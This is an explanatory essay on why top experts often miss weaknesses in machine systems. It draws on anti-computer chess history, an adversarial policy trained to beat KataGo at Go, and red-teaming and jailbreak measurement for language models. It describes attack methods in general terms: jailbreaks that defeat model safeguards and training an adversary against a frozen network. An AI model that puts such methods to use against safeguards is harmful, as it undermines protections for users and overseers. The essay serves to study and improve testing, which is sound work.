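# Why top domain experts often fail to find the weaknesses of machine systems

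## Strong machines, their weaknesses and the people who look for them

At full strength, the program KataGo normally beats even top professionals at the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a much weaker program that won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, at a setting where the researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The weaker program is an adversarial policy, meaning that it was trained only to beat one fixed opponent and not to play well in general. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the weaker program. After a month on a public Go server, it was ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level.

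Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in its play. People tell similar stories about chess engines and the safeguards on language models. The general claim is that top experts in a task often fail to find where a machine fails at it. If that is true, it should affect whom AI companies pay to attack their systems before release and whom they trust to check the systems' work afterwards. The claim could also hold for some fields, such as Go, but not for others, such as medicine.

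### Average case and worst case

A system's average-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it usually receives, such as the games people play or the questions customers send. Its worst-case performance is how well it does on the input it handles worst. Training and ordinary testing both use the usual inputs, so they mostly improve and measure average-case performance. KataGo learned by playing copies of itself, so positions that rarely came up in those games had little influence on what it learned. The adversary wins by steering the game towards a large group of stones that forms a closed loop. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge such groups, which are normally very rare. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the general problem, "out-of-distribution failure", as a system failing on inputs, environments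 or tasks that it did not encounter in training.

A system can have a very high average success rate and still fail every time on certain inputs. Suppose a system can receive a million different inputs, all equally likely, and always fails on ten of them. Its average success rate is 99.999%. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has about a 1% chance of hitting at least one of the ten, and would need roughly 300,000 draws for a 95% chance. Someone who already knows one of the ten can make the system fail on every attempt.

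Language models complicate this, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each prompt a probability p of producing the bad behaviour, and from these they define two measures of risk over n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the largest single probability, max(p₁, …, pₙ).
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if each prompt goes in once, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

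If each of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. The chance is the same if one prompt has a 63% chance of producing a bad answer and the other 9,999 are perfectly safe. An operator who only counts bad answers could not easily tell these two systems apart, but the second has a prompt that an attacker can exploit.

Rare failures can appear without an attacker, simply because a model is used so much. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. The researchers forecast rare failures from small samples by assuming that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption fails when an opponent deliberately searches for weaknesses.

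Taken literally, though, the worst case is not a very useful standard. Go has about 10^172 possible states and perfect play is out of reach, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, the important thing is how hard they are to find. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) includes this difficulty in its definitions. Among other things, nobody can lead a robust Go program into a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and training an adversary against it takes a great deal of computation. How hard a weakness is to find depends on who is searching and with what, so the choice of people matters.

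Average performance is also the right measure for many uses. A club player who uses KataGo to find out where last night's game went wrong is unaffected if it misjudges a shape that did not come up. The worst case matters when somebody gains from making the system fail, or when a single failure is very damaging. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a comparison with nuclear power, where regulators require several layers of defence rather than judging safety by expected outcomes.

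### What the terms mean

A weakness is a repeatable way to make a system fail at something it is supposed to do. It has to be repeatable because one bad answer from a language model may be a fluke. At a public testing exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. Testers also need a standard for what the system is supposed to do. The organisers used the model card, which sets out how the model and its guardrails should behave, and counted significant departures from it as flaws.

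A blind spot is a weakness that the system itself gives no sign of. For example, when KataGo loses a game because of its blind spot, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the decisive capture.

A domain expert is someone with recognised skill or credentials in the task itself, such as a grandmaster, a virologist or a lawyer. Machine-specific skill is knowledge of how a particular kind of system works and fails, which people gain by studying it or using it a lot. A grandmaster may not know how a chess engine picks its moves, and a hobbyist who has spent a year getting chatbots to answer requests they normally refuse may know no chemistry. Companies recruit for both kinds of skill. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that outside testers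 may have "expertise in adversarial testing or relevant domain knowledge". Some people have both, and when one of them finds a weakness, it is hard to tell which kind of knowledge led to it.

A tester, or red teamer, is a person or program that tries to make a system fail before others do. AI developers took the term "red team" from cybersecurity, where it means a group that plays the attacker, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*. An automated attacker is a program, often a language model, that searches for inputs that make another system fail.

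Much of this testing concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many such requests. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some current systems resisted the families of jailbreak tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

A model that responds safely to plain requests may still give unsafe answers under a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by sending a model the same hazardous requests with and without known jailbreaks, then subtracting the share of safe answers under jailbreak from the share without it. Across eight models whose weights anyone can download, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, although three of the eight gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Because the increase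 is an average over many attacks and models, it could hide a single jailbreak that works every time.

An overseer is a person who checks a system's work while it is in use and decides whether to accept it. The EU's AI Act sets a fairly demanding standard for overseers of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article comes into force in December 2027 for one class of high-risk system and in August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

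### Finding, judging and overseeing

Discussions of who should test AI often run three jobs together: finding a failure, judging whether it matters, and catching failures during use.

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about drugs. Someone discovers that the chatbot leaves out a warning about kidney disease if you misspell a certain drug's name. Finding this took patience and a willingness to type odd things, but no medical knowledge. A pharmacist would have to judge whether the missing warning could hurt anyone. A nurse using the chatbot on the ward is unlikely to notice the omission, because the nurse sees only one confidently worded answer and has no reason to suspect that the spelling affected it.

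In Go, recognising a failure takes no effort, because the score shows who lost. Games are therefore very good evidence about who finds failures, but almost no evidence about who can recognise one when there is no score. Microsoft's red team keeps finding and recognising failures separate in its records. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) list the weakness that makes an attack possible separately from its impact, the harm that follows. They add that the harm depends largely on where a model is used. The same model might help someone write fiction or summarise patient records, and summarising the records carries far more risk. In the DEF CON exercise, participants reported flaws, and a separate team of judges worked through the weekend evaluating each report by hand.

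Overseeing differs from both because the overseer does not choose the inputs. A tester can spend a week on strange prompts, while an overseer gets whatever comes in, and the system handles nearly all of it correctly. The invented system above fails once in 100,000 uses, so someone who checks 200 answers a day would wait 500 working days, on average, for the first failure, and would then have to notice it.

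AI agents carry out long chains of actions on a user's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and how reversible an action is. Someone then has to know in advance where failures are likely, so the overseer depends on what the testers found.

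So someone could be poor at one of these jobs and excellent at another. Even if grandmasters were bad at finding weaknesses in chess engines, virologists could still be good at telling a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

### Four views on who finds weaknesses

- Weaknesses come from the way engineers build and train a system, so the people to look for them are those who know that kind of system. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue in this spirit that AI has failure modes of its own, and that security teams will test it better once they recognise them.
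- Automated search can cover far more inputs than any person could, including ones that no sensible person would try. Wang and colleagues suggest that trained attackers may be an important tool for finding weaknesses that years of public use have missed.
- Nobody can tell in advance who will find the next weakness, so the sensible thing is to offer a prize and let anyone try. Credentials then hardly matter, because an attack either works or it doesn't.
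- In a specialist field, a wrong or dangerous answer can look perfectly good to an outsider, so testing needs people who know the field. Ahmad and colleagues make the point for risk assessment, where they say that some questions need specific domain knowledge for thorough testing.

The case for domain experts is largely about judging, and the other views are mainly about finding. Treating these as separate jobs therefore resolves some of the disagreement, but plenty remains.

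People disagree about whether expertise narrows the search for weaknesses. A strong player has learned not to waste time on bad moves, and a virologist tends to ask the same questions as other virologists. If a machine fails on inputs that no competent person would produce, this training leads the expert away from them. But expertise might also lead to weaknesses, because an expert knows which mistakes are easy to make and which are serious, and can start with those.

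Past comparisons between experts and amateurs may also have been unfair. If 300 amateurs each have an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of them will succeed about 95% of the time. A lone expert with a 20% chance will usually fail, so the amateurs will seem to have done better, although the expert is twenty times as likely to succeed as any one of them. Differences in time, pay, access to the system and goals can also make comparisons misleading. For example, the professionals who worked with KataGo were practising and analysing games, and may never have tried to break it.

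Finally, people may no longer add much to what automated attackers find. After DEF CON 2024, CSET listed among its open questions how far this sort of testing can be automated and how much human expertise it needs. If automated attackers could find everything that people find, and more cheaply, it would matter little which people were hired to search, and human experts would be left with judging and overseeing. The answer may also change from year to year. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the value of different methods was shifting as models became better tools for red teaming, and models have improved a great deal since.

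## The case for knowing the machine: anti-computer chess

Chess players were looking for weaknesses in computer programs by the 1970s, and continued until the programs became too strong for anyone to beat. The style of play they developed, anti-computer chess, is probably the best historical support for the view that people who know the machine will find its weaknesses. Some of its best-known practitioners were good players, though well below world class, who had spent a lot of time learning how programs choose their moves.

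### How classical engines choose moves

A classical chess program, or engine, combines a search with a scoring function. The search tries every legal move, every reply, every answer to each reply and so on, down to a set depth. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a single move by one side. At the depth limit the scoring function turns each position into a number. It mostly adds up the pieces (traditionally 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen), with small adjustments for things like the safety of the king. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose whatever is best for itself. If e(s) is the score of position s for the player whose turn it is, the value of s at depth d is:

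- V(s, 0) = e(s)
- V(s, d) = the largest value of −V(s′, d − 1), over every position s′ that one legal move can produce

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching d plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) leads to roughly 35^d positions. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result, cuts this to about 35^(d/2) at best, or about 50 million positions for ten plies. Deep Thought, a leading machine of the late 1980s, could search that many. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) quotes the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik as saying that it got through 150 million positions in three minutes. At that speed, a search of thirty plies would have taken more than five billion years, even with the best pruning.

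Engines were therefore superb at short, forced tactical sequences but had very little information about anything beyond them. If a plan needed fifteen quiet moves to work, its result lay past the depth limit (programmers call this the horizon), and only the scoring function could give any sign of it.

Blocked pawns made this worse. Pawns cannot move backwards, so when they meet head-on they lock, and the position may then change little for dozens of moves. Nothing within the search depth changes the score much, so the engine rates most moves about equally and plays without a plan. A strong human player works out where the pieces should stand when the position opens, and takes as many moves as necessary to get them there.

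Müller and Schaeffer list the weaknesses that players found in the programs of the early 1990s, starting with closed positions. The list also includes many endgames, trapped pieces, sacrifices of material for long-term advantage, and quiet positions, in which engines often made small weakening moves. In a 1993 game, the program Hitech had a rook trapped in mid-board. Material was even, but the rook was useless and Hitech lost. Players also chose odd openings so that the engine could not rely on its opening book, a stored collection of good first moves.

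### Kasparov against X3D Fritz

Former world champion Garry Kasparov's win against the program X3D Fritz in New York in November 2003 is a good example of anti-computer chess. Harding (2003) gives the moves in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* and calls the game Kasparov's best against a computer.

Fritz's opening book led it into a line that Harding thought unsuitable for an engine, and on his sixth move Kasparov pushed a pawn to c5 and began to close the board. By move 12 the pawns on four neighbouring files blocked each other. Kasparov had more room on the queen's side, where he could prepare an attack without hurry. Fritz's natural plan was to advance the pawn in front of its king's bishop and break up the pawn chain from the other end, but it never moved that pawn.

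Instead, the program moved its pieces back and forth. One bishop moved forward and returned on the next move, and Kasparov then won a pawn. One of Fritz's knights went from d7 to b8, back to d7, and on to f8, g6 and e7. The other bishop left its starting square on move 23 and returned to it on move 37. Meanwhile, Kasparov did not castle, and walked his king across the board to shelter behind the locked pawns.

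On move 29 Kasparov gave back the extra pawn and got a protected passed pawn in return, meaning one that another pawn defends and no enemy pawn can stop. Such a pawn may decide the game twenty or thirty moves later, much further ahead than any program of the time could search. He then brought his pieces over and broke through on move 43, and Fritz's programmers resigned two moves later.

Three days earlier, Kasparov had lost to the same program. He was short of time in an open position and overlooked a simple trick of the kind Harding remembers using to win school matches. The type of position seems to have mattered a lot.

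The game is weaker evidence about who finds weaknesses, because Kasparov was also the highest-rated player in the world. The Dutch grandmaster Loek van Wely beat Fritz in a similar way in 2000, and Harding says that such a win takes a very strong player, who can manage it only occasionally. The results of weaker players better support the view that knowledge of the machine counts for more than skill at chess.

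### David Levy and the Elo formula

David Levy was a British international master (the title below grandmaster) with a rating of about 2320. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He played little competitive chess but, as Harding notes, knew more about computer chess than most masters.

In 1978 Levy won the bet by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3½–1½. He drew the first game from a piece down and won the next two by playing soundly and waiting for mistakes. He lost the fourth, in which he tried a sharp gambit, and won the fifth. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the world computer champion, 4–0. His method was to "do nothing but do it very well", a phrase that Müller and Schaeffer repeat.

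How surprising are these results? Elo ratings allow a rough answer. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, a player with rating R has an expected score per game against an opponent with rating Q of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 200-point advantage gives 0.76. The main uncertainty is in the programs' ratings. Chess 4.6, the predecessor of the version Levy played, was rated 2040 in the spring of 1978. Cray Blitz reached 2258 in 1981. Deep Thought, which Levy played in December 1989, had passed 2500 the year before.

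| Levy's opponent | Ratings | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7 (1978) | 2320 v. 2040 | 4.2 out of 5 | 3½ |
| Cray Blitz (1984) | 2320 v. 2258 | 2.4 out of 4 | 4 |
| Deep Thought (1989) | 2320 v. 2500 | 1.0 out of 4 | 0 |

Levy's famous win in 1978 was slightly worse than the ratings predicted, but his 4–0 win against Cray Blitz in 1984 was much better. A player with Levy's rating advantage would win four games in a row about 12% of the time if no games were drawn, and 6% of the time if a fifth were. Cray Blitz had probably improved since 1981, and against a program rated 2400 the chance would have been about 2%, even without draws. So Levy probably had some advantage in 1984 that his rating doesn't account for, though four games is a small sample.

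Levy then lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, weeks after Kasparov had beaten the same machine 2–0. Neither result is surprising. A player rated 180 points below his opponent loses four straight games about 30% of the time if there are no draws. Over the three matches Levy scored 7½ points out of 13, close to the 7.6 that the rating formula predicts. The ratings are rough, and American and international ratings use slightly different scales, but they make a large and lasting advantage from knowing the machine unlikely.

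### The tournaments in The Hague and at Harvard

The Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, had equal numbers of people and programs, and every game paired a person with a program. Many of the early human entrants were local players, and Müller and Schaeffer write that some of them prided themselves on their anti-computer strategies. People without the grandmaster title won the first four tournaments, and the program Hitech won the fifth.

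From 1991 on, the winners were grandmasters. By then the programs were catching up with the human side as a whole, and they finished ahead in 1993 and in each of the last three years. Even so, Yasser Seirawan won all six of his games in 1996, and Yona Kosashvili did the same in 1997.

No grandmaster entered until 1989, so the first three tournaments could not compare grandmasters with specialists. The results therefore do not establish that specialists were best while the programs were weak and that grandmasters took over when playing strength was needed. Müller and Schaeffer warn that the line-ups changed too much from year to year to treat the series as an experiment.

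David Bronstein's record is more informative because his earlier and later results can be compared. Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, entered in 1990 at the age of 66 or 67 and lost two of his six games, one of them to Hitech. He then worked out how to play against computers. In 1992 and 1993 he won the event or shared first place, scoring 11½ points out of 12. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating gap of about 545 points. Bronstein was rated 2405, so his ordinary strength would explain the score only if his opponents averaged about 1860, but programs had been beating grandmasters for years by then. These were the best two of his eight appearances, so they overstate his improvement, but learning still seems to have had a large effect.

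Bronstein agreed that dull, closed positions were the usual way to beat a machine, but he preferred complicated ones. He would give up a pawn, which raised the engine's score for its own position and, he believed, led it to play moves its position didn't justify. Then he attacked its king. The standard advice was unreliable. On 3 May 1995, at the same Aegon tournament, John van der Wiel beat the program Hiarcs by closing the board and biding his time, while Susan Polgar simplified into an endgame against MChess Pro, which was also standard advice, and lost.

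The Harvard Cup, which ran six times between 1989 and 1995, admitted only grandmasters on the human side, so it shows whether some experts were better than others at beating machines. Joel Benjamin had the best score in each of the last three years. In 1994 he scored 81% while the other five grandmasters together scored 57.5%, a difference of about 200 Elo points. In 1995 he scored 75% to their 63%. If the same six equally good players had competed each year, the chance of one of them winning all three times would have been 1 in 36.

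IBM hired Benjamin to work on Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought. According to Harding, he looked after the opening book and gave general advice for the 1996 match against Kasparov, then returned to add more chess knowledge for the rematch. This may be the best argument for machine-specific skill in this history, since a company that badly wanted to beat the world champion was willing to pay for it. But IBM was hiring a strong grandmaster as well as an anti-computer specialist, and much of the job was ordinary chess.

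### Kasparov's mistake in 1997

Even Levy, a leading specialist, underestimated Deep Blue. He predicted that Kasparov would win the 1996 match 6–0, but Kasparov lost the first game and won 4–2.

Before the 1997 rematch, Frederic Friedel of the chess software company ChessBase visited IBM and remarked that Kasparov would win easily if he played anti-computer chess. Kasparov did play it, avoiding his usual openings and aiming for positions that computers were supposed to handle badly. He won the first game with a quiet opening, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the match in the sixth, a 19-move game in which he entered an opening line already known to be bad.

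Harding blames the strategy. Kasparov's preparation didn't give him a clear tactical advantage from the opening in any of the six games, though gaining one was normally among his great strengths. Kasparov later wrote that he had been playing anti-Kasparov chess as well as anti-computer chess.

The machine had also changed. Deep Blue's designer credited its mature play in the second game to a new function for valuing rooks on closed files, the sort of slow positional feature older engines had missed. Kasparov seems to have expected to win in the endgame too, but Deep Blue saved several endgames in which he had the better position. Knowledge of a kind of machine's weaknesses can go out of date in a year if its designers are working to fix them.

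Anti-computer play could still work in 2002, when Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, exchanged queens early against Deep Fritz and built up a two-point lead. He then blundered a piece, miscalculated a sacrifice in the next game and drew the match 4–4. He had found a weakness he could use more than once, but he still had to play eight games without a serious mistake. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik says that by around 2010 humans had no chance against computers.

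### Blocking the board

Some people kept looking for weaknesses after that, though they were mostly trying to draw. The most persistent may be Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian amateur who posts on a computer chess forum under the name Father. In 2021 he posted a three-minute game in which he was rated 1620 and his computer opponent 2555. *Where is Father famous anti computer chess player* gives all 81 moves. Restrepo locked the pawns together and then moved his pieces back and forth. Neither side moved a pawn in the last 37 moves, and the game ended in a draw.

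The draw proves little by itself. With a 935-point gap, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about half a point every 110 games, and Restrepo did not report how many games he had lost. But the method matters more than the score because it works for a reason that also applies to other games.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, explained the flaw in Restrepo's thread. Engines such as Stockfish had no instruction to avoid blocking the board when they were winning, even when this made a draw unavoidable. Developers improve an engine by testing it against other engines, which very rarely block the board against each other, so fixing the flaw never raised the test score. Kaufman said testing against humans still had some value because it revealed flaws that games between engines normally did not.

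Komodo's developers made a special effort to avoid fully blocked positions, and Kaufman credited Restrepo as one of the reasons. A player with a modest rating helped improve one of the strongest engines in the world by finding a weakness that its makers' tests were almost certain to miss. Nothing in the account suggests that a grandmaster could not have found it, but a grandmaster who wants to beat an engine has little reason to spend years collecting draws, which Restrepo was happy to do.

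Kaufman added the caveat that, as far as he knew, Restrepo had never beaten a computer except on time, when the engine's settings did not allow enough for internet delay. Restrepo says he has won thousands of games, most of them on time.

A similar claim from 2012 shows how easily such results mislead. Miroslav Kvicala, a player rated 2035, announced a draw against Komodo 4, apparently running on a phone, after about 30 losses. In *Man vs machine*, Kaufman estimated Komodo's strength under those conditions at about 2650. He wrote that half a point from 31 games implied a rating difference of about 600 points, roughly the difference between the two ratings.

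Turning the Elo formula round gives the difference that a score implies:

400 × log₁₀(30.5 / 0.5) ≈ 714

This is more than Kaufman's 600, which fits the older version of the Elo system. That version uses a normal curve and gives 606. Kaufman's conclusion holds under either version. At the actual gap of 615 rating points, the older version predicts a score of 0.5 from 31 games and the newer one predicts 0.9. Kvicala scored 0.5, so his knowledge of engines did not visibly help him.

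Kvicala answered that the losses were irrelevant, because nobody would care about a thousand losses to Kramnik if he won once. For finding weaknesses, this is partly right, provided the win can be repeated. Later that month he posted two wins against another engine, Critter, that began with the same nine moves by each side, which comes closer to showing a real weakness. Another forum member replied that such games only exploited poor opening books, which people had known about for 40 years.

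### Odds games against Leela

Today the strongest human players need a head start against engines. In odds chess, the stronger side begins without one or more of its pieces. Ordinary engines are not very good at playing with this handicap. Kaufman gives the same reason as for blocked boards, that an engine playing itself from such a position always loses and so never learns to put up useful resistance. Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have therefore trained special versions of its neural-network engine for odds games.

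In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played 16 fast games against the version that starts without a knight, and lost 2–14. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) used the match to illustrate the gulf between people and engines. Nakamura had done well compared with other players from the world's top 50, who had scored 4% against the same version in 80 games, without a win, according to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura later lost 4½–9½ even when the engine started without a rook.

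Anyone can play these engines online, and some people have played them thousands of times. If machine-specific skill still counts for much, those people should do better than their ratings predict. The most suggestive evidence is a leaderboard for the version that starts without its queen, which a forum member copied into Kaufman's thread. An account called Catecan, which appears to be Restrepo's, ranked eleventh with a rating of 2626 and had played 3,421 games, the most of anyone in the top 100. A few months earlier, the same account had shown a rating of 2030 in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. The two ratings may not be on the same scale, so the difference doesn't establish a 600-point advantage. Still, Restrepo says he was the only person on the list who was not a strong player, and eleventh place is hard to explain without practice against that engine.

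A prize challenge in 2026 was less encouraging. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which the engine started without its queen and the human started without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with an online blitz rating above 2500 who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower allowed speed, three minutes each plus one second per move.

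Only Jeffery Xiong won the prize, scoring 20–14 after a losing first day. He said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds version beforehand had helped. He was also one of the best blitz players in the world. According to Leela Chess Zero, his international blitz rating was above 2700 and the engine's performance was about 2582, which gives him an expected score of at least 22½ from 34 games. On the website's own ratings, with Xiong above 2850 and the engine at about 2860, his expected score was about 16½. His 20 points were therefore a little below expectation on the international scale and above it on the website's. Other players with ratings above the engine's failed to break even, so practice may have helped Xiong, but nobody has compared practised and unpractised players of the same strength.

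Results in slower games also follow players' ratings fairly closely. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which the engine started without a rook and the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. The engine won 18 and lost five. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, so there seems to be no trick that removes the need to play well. Kaufman estimates that, at these speeds, a human needs a rating of about 2400 to play the engine evenly with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

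Raw results can also mislead the other way, by making the engine look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning consistently tend to stop playing or switch to a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing carry on. This would also hide some of what players learn.

Small exploitable habits remain. Participants in the 2026 challenge noticed that the engine would usually allow a draw by repetition if it was far behind, although draws did not help them win the prize. Another player, in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, noticed that the knight-odds version would enter sharp, well-studied openings, and kept trying until it played into a gambit he had once written an article about. He failed several times before he won. He needed knowledge of the machine to find the habit, as well as unusual knowledge of chess to exploit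 it. Such discoveries may not last long. When a player reported reusing memorised opening moves against the queen-odds version, someone replying in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* promised to change its opening book to make this harder.

Top engines can still misjudge blocked positions, even without a handicap. In April 2025 Stockfish scored its position against another engine, Leela, as an almost certain win. Leela exploited this weakness by giving up its queen and setting up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot enter. The Spectator comments that people can easily see what Stockfish missed. The game was drawn after 132 moves.

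## The case for automated search: beating the strongest Go programs

KataGo learned Go by playing itself, which left a weakness much like the one chess engines had in blocked positions. People found the chess weakness over years of play, while a program found KataGo's after about a million training games against it. The Go result is probably the best evidence that automated search can find weaknesses experts have missed, although people made several of the decisions that led to the discovery.

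### Liberties, groups and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid of points. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. The empty points next to a stone along the grid lines are its liberties, so a stone in the middle of an empty board has four. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties, so two stones side by side in the middle of an empty board have six. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board.

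Players often stop fighting over a group long before this happens. They call a group dead once its owner can no longer save it, and the opponent usually leaves it and plays somewhere more useful. A player can pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins, counting both stones and the empty points they surround. Losing one very large group usually loses the game.

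### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move (its policy) and estimates the chance of winning (its value). The search uses these to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step counts as a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman with more than about 128 visits per move.

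To decide which line to extend from a position x, the search goes to the next position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already searched from c onwards, π(c) is the network's probability for the move that leads to c, N(x) and N(c) are the numbers of positions searched from x and from c onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions. The second favours moves that have a high probability under the network but that the search has explored little. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the best continuation for the opponent in the same way.

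Both terms depend on the network. If the network gives a doomed group a high value, the search will correct the mistake only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not let the attack use the network's weights. They call this grey-box access. Anyone could have had the same access, because KataGo is free to download.

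They trained their adversary in much the same way as KataGo, with a few changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Its search used a formula like the one above on its own turns, but drew a move from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns. The search could therefore take advantage of mistakes that KataGo was likely to make, whereas an ordinary search would have assumed a good reply.

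The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost nearly every game to a strong opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold.

The first adversary they trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner, put a few stones in KataGo's much larger area and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer scoring rules it lost most of its area because of those few stones. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The automated search had settled on this easy win, so people had to block it before a more serious weakness turned up. The researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, then trained a second adversary against the patched version. That adversary found the weakness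 with loops.

According to Tseng and colleagues, the second adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with a lot of search. By the end of the adversary's training, KataGo was searching with up to 131,072 visits a move.

The whole run took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used no more than 14% as much compute. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the figure to about 10%.

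The adversary took less computation to train than KataGo because it had much less to learn. It needed only one way of beating one opponent, so a network that takes about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's was big enough. It trained on 1 million games, while KataGo had trained on 57 million. Most of the computation came late in the run, when KataGo was searching heavily in every game. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Still, 2,223 GPU-days is about six years on a single GPU, more than most hobbyists could afford.

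### The attack on the board

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the adversary, playing White, made poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its own chances was above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. From move 74, the adversary surrounded KataGo's stones in that area over more than 100 moves, while those stones linked up into a closed loop around the small square. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and losing the loop lost it the game.

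KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays near 100% until just before the capture, while the adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still wins most games. Its win rate fell from 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million, although the adversary used only 600. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. With that much search, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also tested five positions in which KataGo, playing with 1 million visits, had its last chance to save the game. Even with 1 billion visits, it played a losing move in all five.

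Other programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both of which are normally superhuman. These scores are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, not theirs. Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, wrote in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explanation of the attack, that a human who scored 3.5% against the world's top player would rank in the top 250.

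### Why the network misjudges loops

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in another comment on the same post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer information moves only from one point of the board to its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network probably passes running totals from stone to stone. If the total arriving from the east is three and the stone itself has one liberty, the network passes a total of four on to the west.

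This works if the group is a line or a branching tree, because a total that travels outwards never comes back. In a loop, the total returns to where it started and the same liberties are added again. If a loop has eight liberties, a total that goes round twice reaches 16, which makes the group look very safe.

Wu had some evidence for this. In many misjudged positions, KataGo's evaluation became correct once he broke the loop, even if the stones inside it were still surrounded. A counting method that handled loops properly would be harder to learn, and Wu guessed that large, dangerous loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn one. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

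Wang and colleagues got similar results when they changed the colour of one stone to break a loop. This hardly affected the real state of the game, but it dramatically changed the evaluation in many versions of KataGo.

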